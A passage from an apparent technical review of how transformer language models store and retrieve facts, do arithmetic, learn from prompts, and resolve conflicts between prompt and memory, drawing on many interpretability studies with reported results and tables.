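A subject's vector thus often contains answers in a form that a later layer could select from. Ravfogel and colleagues say that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, and it doesn't show which component selects the answer. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 also fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early feed-forward layers add attributes to the subject's vector and attention later extracts one. In that case, the feed-forward layers look facts up and attention selects among them, the reverse of their roles in the one-layer model.

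Pretrained models have some hidden units that could help select by relation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports units in Llama 2 that respond to a relation rather than to particular subjects. Deactivating more of them made the model fail on more facts with that relation. But a unit could behave the same way by promoting all countries whenever the answer should be a country, without selecting anything from the subject's vector.

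Questions that chain several facts limit what selection can do. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of this person?" by selection alone, the person's vector must already hold the answer to every possible chain of relations. With ten relations and chains of three, that is 1,000 answers per person. Ravfogel and colleagues give two alternatives. The feed-forward layers can be wide enough to hold a table of all $NR$ facts, or the model can write out the intermediate answer (the wife's name) and then fetch that name's embedding for the next step. In their experiments, one-layer models with learned embeddings that wrote out the steps were almost always right, even with four steps and 16 relations. Accuracy dropped sharply without the written steps.

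In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by using Texas as an intermediate step. The model doesn't write the word "Texas", so it can't look up that word's embedding. The simplest explanation is that weights after the embedding store the link from each state to its capital.

Structured embeddings may not be universal even in small models. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) argues that Transformers tend to store facts in the arrangement of their embeddings, and suggests that this would make individual facts harder to edit. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small Transformers to memorise which node follows which in a 60-node network. The models learned every kind of network perfectly, but the correlation between distances in the network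 and distances between the learned vectors was 0.63 for networks that mix local and long-range links and only 0.04 for simple chains and loops. This doesn't contradict Ravfogel and colleagues, because a node's vector can contain the identity of the next node in readable form without lying close to that node's vector.

### Arithmetic

Arithmetic, unlike random facts, has general rules that a feed-forward layer could learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the upper half of the network produce the answer. About 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model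 to answer correctly.

Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its value promotes the numbers in that range. Other units respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the two numbers. In a simplified account of how the model computes 226 − 68, one unit promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, a second promotes numbers that end in 8, and a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets support from all three, so no single unit has to identify it as the answer.

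An automated procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the units for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fit that pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other sums. One would expect this partial drop if each answer draws on several patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a true algorithm. A unit for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 different subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, so it should work for many that never appeared in training, which makes it closer to a rule than to an entry in a table. But when the model got a problem wrong, just as many of these units applied as when it got one right, and together they gave the right answer slightly less support, which would not happen with a correct subtraction algorithm.

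A general operation should also work when the wording changes. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short stories. They ranked the important units separately for each format and found the greatest overlap among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 units per layer corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random units corrected almost none.

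The late layers evidently use these units in much the same way in all three formats. The transfer is weaker evidence that the units do the same computation each time, because the copied activations come from a run that had already reached the right answer. Only 31% of the shared units matched exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, although the matches overlapped considerably.

### A late layer that adjusts predictions

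Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes in plain terms what 27 of the 3,072 units in GPT-2 small's last feed-forward layer do. Seven are active on most tokens, and each responds to a different sign that the text is predictable, such as a clause continuing. The other 20 matter mainly when the next word is hard to predict. Some make common words like "the" more likely, some make wrong candidates less likely, and some detect boundaries such as the end of a paragraph.

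The seven units indicate whether the layer will be useful. The layer raised the average probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points when none of them was active and lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were. Balogh calls the 27 units a routing program, meaning that they reflect how the layer determines whether to adjust a prediction. However, they indicate what the layer will do more than they control it. Silencing the unit that best marks difficult tokens changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and silencing all 20 units in the second group raised it by only 2.1%. The roughly 3,040 remaining units account for most of the layer's effect, and Balogh could not interpret them individually.

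Balogh also looked for knowledge neurons in this layer, using Dai and colleagues' scores on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7 of the 20 highest-scoring units for each prompt belonged to the readable 27, and many of the same units scored highly for nearly every fact. Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. These units appear to favour common words and suppress an answer already in the residual stream. But Balogh took the top units for each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues kept only those shared by several wordings of a fact, to remove units of this kind.

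In another test, Balogh added up the outputs of the unreadable units for 160 facts. The sum put the right answer among the top ten tokens in only 18 cases, including "300,000 km per second" but none of the 15 capital cities. This layer isn't where GPT-2 small looks up capitals. Earlier feed-forward layers may look them up, and Balogh accepts that middle layers promote correct attributes. Balogh also suggests that ROME changes routing decisions rather than stored facts. But ROME works best in the middle layers of a much larger model, which this study didn't examine.

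### What "memory" still predicts

Supporters of the memory view can reply that all these units are still key–value pairs. Nikankin and colleagues describe the arithmetic unit as having a key that matches certain subtractions and a value that promotes their possible results. In *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026) call a layer that computes both a key–value memory and a "dynamic computational engine". In an artificial task, they found separate groups of units in the layer for sums and for maximums, and ablation showed that each group mattered for its own operation.

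The reply is right about the form of the layer, but even a layer with random weights has this form, so the reply makes the memory view almost impossible to refute. If the form alone makes a layer a memory, Ravfogel and colleagues' selector is one too, although it contains no facts.

The key-value view makes predictions if it says more about what the keys and values contain, such as that each value promotes tokens that suit the pattern its key detects. This prediction fits many arithmetic units well, but only some of the units Geva and colleagues examined in ordinary text. The view also allows for computation, because a key can be broad or narrow. A unit that responds only to the Space Needle is like an entry in a phone book, while one that covers 26,000 subtractions is more like a rule, with many possible degrees in between.

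A stricter prediction is that a model can't use a new fact until its feed-forward weights change. This is false for Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer models, but the question is still open for large language models. ROME shows that changing these weights is enough to change an answer, but not that it is necessary. One could test this by leaving the weights alone, adding an invented attribute to a subject's vector in the middle of the network, and checking whether the later layers produce that attribute when the question is about it and not otherwise. If they do, this would show that the later feed-forward layers don't need their own entry for the fact, though the model might still normally look it up in the earlier ones.

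## Whether learning from the prompt is the work of attention alone

A model can often infer a task from a few worked examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The examples can influence the answer only through attention, but researchers disagree about whether attention also does the rest of the computation, and whether it does so by copying.

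*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" as an example of an extractive task, where the answer is "pen", the first word in its list. Its example of an abstractive task is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the answer is "Cairo". On the copying view, attention heads can solve the extractive task by copying the right word, so the model should perform fairly well without many of its feed-forward layers. The abstractive prompt doesn't contain "Cairo". Heads can bring "Egypt" and information about the examples to the last position, but the model must have learned the link between Egypt and Cairo in training. If feed-forward layers supply that link, removing them should hurt performance much more on the abstractive task than on the extractive one.

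### From a country to its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed this step in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model one solved example (France and Paris) and asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they projected the residual stream at the last position onto the vocabulary. "Poland" was the top token for several layers, up to layer 18. In layer 19, the feed-forward layer's output changed the top token to "Warsaw", which remained on top in the later layers.

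Merullo and colleagues saved that output, here called $o_{\text{city}}$, and tested whether it would work for other countries:

$$x_{\text{China}} + o_{\text{city}} \approx x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

They gave the model a repeating string of unrelated words, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The string leads the model to predict "China" next and contains no hint about capital cities. They then replaced the outputs of the last five or six feed-forward layers with the saved vector. They did the same with one vector for capitalising a word and another for putting a verb in the past tense.

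Beijing rose to the top of the ranking. Across all countries, the capital-city vector moved the right capital from about 10th place to about 3rd on average and put it first in 21.3% of cases, but it had no real effect in about 37%. Although this vector came from a single prompt about Poland, it also worked for US states, moving their capitals from about 17th place to 4th. The capitalising vector put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and the past-tense vector did so in 7.8%.

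The vector was the same for every country, so it can't contain the individual capitals. The late feed-forward layers can't have looked them up either, because the vector had replaced their outputs. So the link between China and Beijing must have come from elsewhere, such as the arrangement of the embeddings or what earlier layers had added to the vector for China. This explanation fits the fact that the right capital already ranked around 10th without the intervention. In this case, the late layers behave more like Ravfogel and colleagues' selector than like a phone book, even though the answer comes from training.

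The method applies to a narrow range of tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested six more tasks and found no sign of it for relations where several inputs can share an answer, such as a country's official language or a writer's nationality. In GPT-J, saved vectors worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming past tenses.

### Removing feed-forward layers

To compare extractive and abstractive tasks directly, Merullo and colleagues used questions about coloured objects. The prompt lists some objects, asks for the colour of one and gives the answer, then asks a similar question about a new list. The two versions of the prompt differ by a single character, the first letter of the example answer. If that answer is "silver", the model should copy "brown" from the new list. If it is "Silver", the model should change "brown" to "Brown", which doesn't appear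 in the prompt.

Merullo and colleagues removed feed-forward layers in groups, starting from the top of the network. Removing 24 of these layers from BLOOM cut 39 billion of its 176 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 17% on the extractive version and by 73%, to 1%, on the abstractive version. The same pattern appeared in five other models and on questions about capitals with and without the answer in the prompt.

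The two versions are so similar that general damage to the model can't easily explain the difference. But the colour task provides little evidence about memory for facts, since the model only has to capitalise a word. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the top third of the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on the abstractive version from 41% to 4.5%, and replacing them with the capitalising vector raised it to 29.5%. So most of what these layers contributed was the same for every colour. The questions about capital cities require facts, but the extractive version includes the answer, which makes it much easier and perhaps less sensitive to damage.

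Nor do the results show that copying needs no feed-forward layers, because Merullo and colleagues left the lower ones in place. *Reading Without a Reader* tested a lower part of the network when it compared top induction heads with the whole feed-forward layers (MLPs) beside them on an extractive task. As a control, it also removed 24 random heads, one at a time. The last column gives the number of standard deviations by which the top head's effect exceeded the average effect of a random head:

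| Model | Top induction score | Fall in copying score without the head | Without the feed-forward layer | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | 0.258 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.056 | 0.123 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.08 |
| OPT 125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 0.144 | 9.57 |
| OPT 350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.48 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 2.158 | 0.89 |
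| Pythia 160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 0.650 | 4.25 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | −0.270 | 2.07 |

Removing the top head had a significant effect in OPT 125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, and in all three it did more damage than removing the feed-forward layer. In the other five models, removing the feed-forward layer did more damage, but removing the top head had no clear effect beyond that of removing a random head. One of these five is Pythia 70M, which has only 48 heads, so losing almost any of them may do considerable harm. The weak results for the GPT-2 family may reflect redundancy, since Wang found that GPT-2 medium could lose its five strongest induction heads and still copy well.

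The paper concludes only that "induction circuits are causally implicated in ICL, not that attention dominates the MLP" (ICL is in-context learning, and the MLP is the feed-forward layer). A ranking of the two would be hard to interpret, because the experiment has no random control for the feed-forward layers. But the losses in Pythia 70M and 160M suggest that some lower feed-forward layers help with copying, or at least that small models can't easily copy without them.

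### How the examples convey the task

In the abstractive task, the model also has to learn from the examples that it should name a capital rather than, say, a language. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry this information, using over 40 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

For each task $t$, they gave the model prompts with ten examples and calculated each head's average output at the last position, $\bar a_h^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its saved average. A head's score is how much this raises the probability $P$ of the right answer $y$ for the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$:

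$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

In GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the highest scores across tasks, out of 448. These heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs is the task's function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up often made the model perform the task without any examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, using only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples:

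| Model | No examples | No examples, with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector it outputs Amsterdam.

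Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector simply makes certain words, such as capital cities, more likely in general. When they projected the capitals vector onto the vocabulary, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, which fits this explanation. They then built new vectors that matched the originals' scores for their top 100 tokens. The new capitals vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, and the new antonym vector reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%.

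Antonyms also rule out a fixed shift from each word to its answer. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", then

$$x_{\text{big}} + v = x_{\text{small}}, \qquad x_{\text{small}} + v = x_{\text{big}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

so the vector would have to be zero. Something after the vector must therefore treat the two words differently. Todd and colleagues found further evidence for this when they added function vectors near the top of the network, where the vectors had almost no effect. A vector that worked by directly raising the answer's score should still have worked there.

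Attention thus delivers a compact description of the task, and later layers carry out the task. Feed-forward layers are the obvious candidates, since Merullo and colleagues found that some of them turn countries into capitals. Perhaps the capitals function vector causes a later feed-forward layer to produce something like $o_{\text{city}}$, but neither study tested this. Todd and colleagues didn't identify the layers that carry out the task, and later attention heads may contribute. They also searched only attention heads, so their method couldn't have found a feed-forward layer that helps work out the task from the examples.

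How the heads find the relevant examples varies by task. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), their attention depends more on the question when the task is naming capitals, and more on the examples when it is forming past tenses. Hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers that also carry information between positions, rely on attention too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that steering through attention had the dominant effect in two such models, both for tasks that draw on stored knowledge and for tasks that draw on the prompt.

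### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

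Because of this relationship, removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

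The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with the earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Predicting later tokens in ordinary text often means repeating names and phrases, which induction heads do well.

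These results weaken the claim that copying tokens drives few-shot learning, but not the claim that attention does. Yin and Steinhardt removed only attention heads, so they can't show how much the feed-forward layers contribute.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads became strong.

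### Copying a meaning

Translation is hard to classify as copying or recall. A model translating the French "pommes de terre" has to produce "potatoes", a word that isn't in the prompt, although its meaning is. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept induction heads", which copy such meanings, in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To find attention heads that copy whole words, researchers used words that Llama 2 7B splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They placed the word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string, so that the model should predict "w" next. They patched each head's output at this point into a run without the earlier copy of the word, and measured the probability of "ax" one step later. If patching a head raises this probability, the head has probably passed on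 the whole word rather than just its next token. These heads tend to attend to the end of the word, whereas ordinary (token) induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

Feucht and colleagues then removed one kind of head or the other while the model processed lists of ten words. In Llama 2 7B, removing the token induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense. The model could still copy English words in both cases, presumably because either kind of head can copy them. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but removing token induction heads from Pythia 6.9B had less clear effects. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

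Removing 32 token induction heads made the models paraphrase text they had been asked to copy. Llama 2 7B changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times", and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Further patching in Llama 2 7B separated a word's meaning from the translation task. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. The separation isn't complete, since the strongest concept head in each Llama model is also its strongest function-vector head.

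The copying view fits these heads if copying includes passing on a meaning. But the model first has to assemble that meaning from several tokens, and after a head passes it on, later parts of the model have to combine it with the target language to produce a Chinese word. Feed-forward layers may do some of both, but Feucht and colleagues studied only the heads.

### Training without a reward for copying

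If a model must learn induction before it can learn abstractive tasks, a model that barely learns to copy should also be bad at those tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training billion-parameter models either normally or with a method called Hapax, which ignored the loss at every token that an induction head could predict, meaning that the token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the text. At the second "Mrs Dursley", for example, the loss for predicting "Dursley" was ignored. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

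By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower with Hapax. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, a model that ignored the same number of tokens at random repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%. The Hapax model reached 13.3%.

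Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. In a second version of the test, they removed examples that had the same answer as the question:

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
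| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Judgements about sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Overall, Hapax did about as well as ordinary training in the standard test and better when the correct answer was excluded from the examples. The standard test somewhat favors ordinary models, which can score by copying a common answer from the examples. Copying always fails in the second test. Hapax training creates the opposite bias, because it rewards a model for predicting new continuations and never for repeating old ones. Avoiding the answers in the examples helps when all of them are wrong, so this bias may explain part of Hapax's lead in the second test.

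Hapax and the ordinary model began to learn abstractive tasks at about the same time. Hapax showed no sudden rise in Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning. The ordinary model didn't either when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict, which suggests that the rise in normal training mostly reflects copying.

The models are weak at many of the tasks, with only 4% to 6% accuracy in translation. The main comparison uses a single training run of each kind, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Hapax also reduced copying without eliminating it, so a little induction might still be necessary. But function-vector heads and concept heads formed in the Hapax model too, and its function-vector heads still mattered for abstractive tasks. Evidently, these heads can form without the sudden burst of induction heads that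 precedes them in ordinary training.

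## What happens when the prompt contradicts what the model learned

If a prompt says "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland, a model can copy "London" or recall "Warsaw". If attention layers copy from context and feed-forward layers recall facts, attention should favour "London" and feed-forward layers should favour "Warsaw". But attention also moves facts that feed-forward layers have already retrieved, so an attention head that raises the score of "Warsaw" needn't contradict this division. A head that works against copying, or a feed-forward layer that favours "London", would be harder to explain.

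### What sways the choice

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with one another's capitals and gave Pythia and GPT-2 models 62,992 prompts that each named a false capital. The models gave the capital they had learned more often for countries that appear often in the training text. They also followed the prompt less often when the false capital was a common name, such as Beijing. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the models relied more on memory, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

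Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. Size still mattered, although the trend varied between families. Frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the models but none in Qwen3 14B and 32B. With the original wording, these two models gave the learned capital in only 0% and 2% of cases, so frequency may have had almost nothing to affect.

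Wording had a much larger effect. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question, both Qwen models gave the learned capital about 95% of the time. Pythia 2.8B gave the prompt's answer 93% of the time when a paragraph about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, up from 29% without it. A simple account based on induction heads wouldn't predict this increase, and the effect was inconsistent in other model families. Whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory therefore varies with how the prompt is written, and a head that promotes one answer under one wording may not do so under another.

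### Heads that favour each answer

To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues projected the output $o_h$ of each of Pythia 1.4B's 384 heads onto the vocabulary and compared the two cities:

$$w_{\text{London}}\cdot o_h - w_{\text{Warsaw}}\cdot o_h$$

Here $w$ is the output matrix's vector for each city. They called a head an in-context head if this difference was consistently positive, and a memory head if it was consistently negative. They then multiplied the value vectors of one head at a time by a constant.

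Multiplying the strongest memory head's values by −0.7 raised the share of prompt answers from 26% to 86% and cut learned answers from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it, so the change overstates what the head normally does. Shifting the model toward learned answers was harder, and strengthening the same head raised their share only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger shift may require changing feed-forward layers too. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also finds that copying is easier to induce than recall.

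The memory head seems to specialise in geography. Its output weights mostly promote place names, and the same rescaling failed on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. There, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones.

The measure also doesn't show how a memory head works. A head can make the difference negative by raising the score for "Warsaw" or by lowering the score for "London", and only the first would be recall.

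### Favouring the fact by blocking the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and tracked the prompt's answer ("Google") and the learned answer ("Apple") through the layers. GPT-2 small gave the prompt's answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. In its early layers, the learned answer was easiest to read at the subject ("iPhone"), where the first feed-forward layer roughly doubled that answer's score, and the prompt's answer was easiest to read at the word "Google". In later layers, both answers became strong at the last position.

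Ortu and colleagues measured how much more each attention and feed-forward layer added to the score of "Google" than to that of "Apple" at the last position. Attention layers nearly always made the larger difference. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The attention layers' contribution peaked at about 1.3 and the feed-forward layers' at about 0.7, both in favour of the prompt's answer. Some late feed-forward layers therefore favour "Google", whereas they should favour "Apple" if attention only copied and feed-forward layers only recalled. They may only be strengthening an answer that attention has just brought to the last position. The measure also misses what feed-forward layers contribute by adding "Apple" at the subject, because it covers only the last position.

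Two heads in GPT-2 small's last two layers accounted for almost 70% of the network's total push towards the learned answer, "Apple". Removing both cut the share of learned answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. These heads attended mainly to the prompt's answer, "Google", and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of learned answers rose to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. Most of the support for the learned answer at the last position therefore passes through attention, and much of that support comes from lowering the score of the prompt's answer.

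*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already studied one of these two heads on ordinary web text. In its example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love" because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves "war" ahead.

The head's weights fit this account. Let $\tilde e_t$ be the vector for token $t$ after the first feed-forward layer, and $w_t$ its vector in the output matrix. When the head attends to $t$, it changes that token's own score by

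$$w_t^\top W_{OV}\,\tilde e_t$$

For a copying head, this is typically positive. Here it is strongly negative: for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose scores fall most. To test where the head attends, McDougall and colleagues used the output vector of a token $s$ as the query, as if earlier layers were predicting $s$:

$$w_s^\top W_{QK}\,\tilde e_t$$

For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself ($t = s$). When the researchers removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

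This explains the negative name-movers in the indirect-object circuit and some of the compensation that follows an ablation. Removing the heads that copy a name leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, so the name's score falls less than expected. Suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation in that task.

Why training produces such heads is uncertain. They may keep the model from being overconfident, or they may correct crude copying by earlier heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that suppression of a repeated name develops later in training than copying, which fits the second explanation.

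The head can do this without storing who developed the iPhone. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting true statements in the prompt, and found that the heads that had favoured the learned answer could suppress the true answer too. When the prompt is false, suppressing the copied answer favours the fact as a side effect.

Dotsinski and colleagues found other reasons for caution about the original experiment. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned cars or computers, and many of the product names included the maker, like "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The model could therefore have copied the supposedly learned answer from the prompt. In most other subject areas, strengthening the two heads still left the prompt's answer more likely than the learned one.

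The repeated sentence also encourages copying. Turning it into a question raised GPT-2 small's share of learned answers from 5% to 50%, though the two sets of prompts differed somewhat. When Dotsinski and colleagues also strengthened the two heads, the model gave the prompt's answer in only 175 of 4,329 cases, but in about 1,400 it gave neither that answer nor the learned one. This would be expected if the heads rule out one candidate without supplying another.

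In Llama 3.1 8B, the same approach had little effect. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the learned answer, or removing the one that most favoured the prompt's answer, raised the share of learned answers from 15% to at most 22%. The choice between the two answers may depend on more heads in this model, or vocabulary projection may have missed the important ones.

### Interventions on both kinds of layer

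These interventions changed only attention heads, a limit that *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies conflicts between learned facts, acknowledges in its own experiments. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, patched both kinds of component at the last position in Vicuna 7B, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models a passage and a question, and looked for the components whose corruption made the model lose its answer:

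| Component | When the model answers from the passage | When it answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | About 10 account for nearly all of the effect | More than 30 needed |
| Feed-forward layers | Little effect in Vicuna and Phi-3, but one layer matters greatly in Llama 3 8B | Greater effect in all three models |

This fits the clean division fairly well, and the larger number of heads for memory is unsurprising if attention has to deliver the facts. However, the experiment doesn't quite test conflict, because Basu and colleagues made the models answer from memory by replacing the answer in the passage with something implausible, such as a dash. That left no plausible answer to copy. The exception in Llama 3 8B is its last feed-forward layer. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B supplied about half of each answer's final score, so this layer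 may strengthen whichever answer reaches it.

Other work connects feed-forward layers with answers that ignore the prompt. *ParamMute* (2025) finds that such answers coincide with greater activity in certain feed-forward layers, and proposes suppressing those layers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study that attributes such answers both to copying heads in the attention layers, which fail to retain the context, and to feed-forward layers, which overwrite it with learned knowledge.

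The roles of attention and feed-forward layers can change with the strength of the conflict. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) zeroed these layers one at a time in a Gemma model. When the prompt contained no false claim, zeroing almost any layer made the right capital less likely. When a whole paragraph supported a false capital, zeroing almost any layer of either kind made the right one more likely. This suggests that feed-forward layers were helping to produce the prompt's answer, but the right capital started at a probability of only about 3%, so almost any disruption of the prompt's answer could have raised it.

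Li and colleagues also ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. Removing two of the top four had the opposite effect after a false paragraph. This is a small sample from one model, but it suggests that labels such as "memory head" describe a head's effect on a particular kind of prompt. The effects of several heads also didn't add up. In one test with false paragraphs, changing the three most helpful heads raised the learned answer's probability to 24%, but changing the top ten raised it only to 14%.

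*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) offers the best evidence about how the two kinds of layer interact when the prompt contradicts what the model learned. The study tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Ministral 3 8B, which read both text and images. The prompt made a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the tower by name or with a picture. The models generally gave the learned answer more often when shown a picture. Gemma gave the learned country for 83% of buildings shown in pictures, but only 2% of those named in text.

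Paraselli and colleagues first removed feed-forward outputs at the tokens of the name or picture, five layers at a time. With pictures, this shifted the models' preference towards the prompt's answer, so these layers had been supporting the learned one. With names, it made much less difference. They then tested whether attention to the false claim had already weakened recall at the name:

1. They blocked attention from the name to the false claim. The models' preference shifted strongly towards the learned answer.
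2. They blocked the same attention again, but kept the feed-forward outputs at the name as they had been in the normal run. Most of the shift disappeared.

Attention to the false claim therefore mattered mainly because it changed what later feed-forward layers did. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that this attention suppresses those layers' recall of the learned fact. This does not happen with pictures because the model needs more layers to identify what they show. When the researchers fed late-layer picture vectors back into the first layer, the model gave the learned answer almost as rarely as it did with names.

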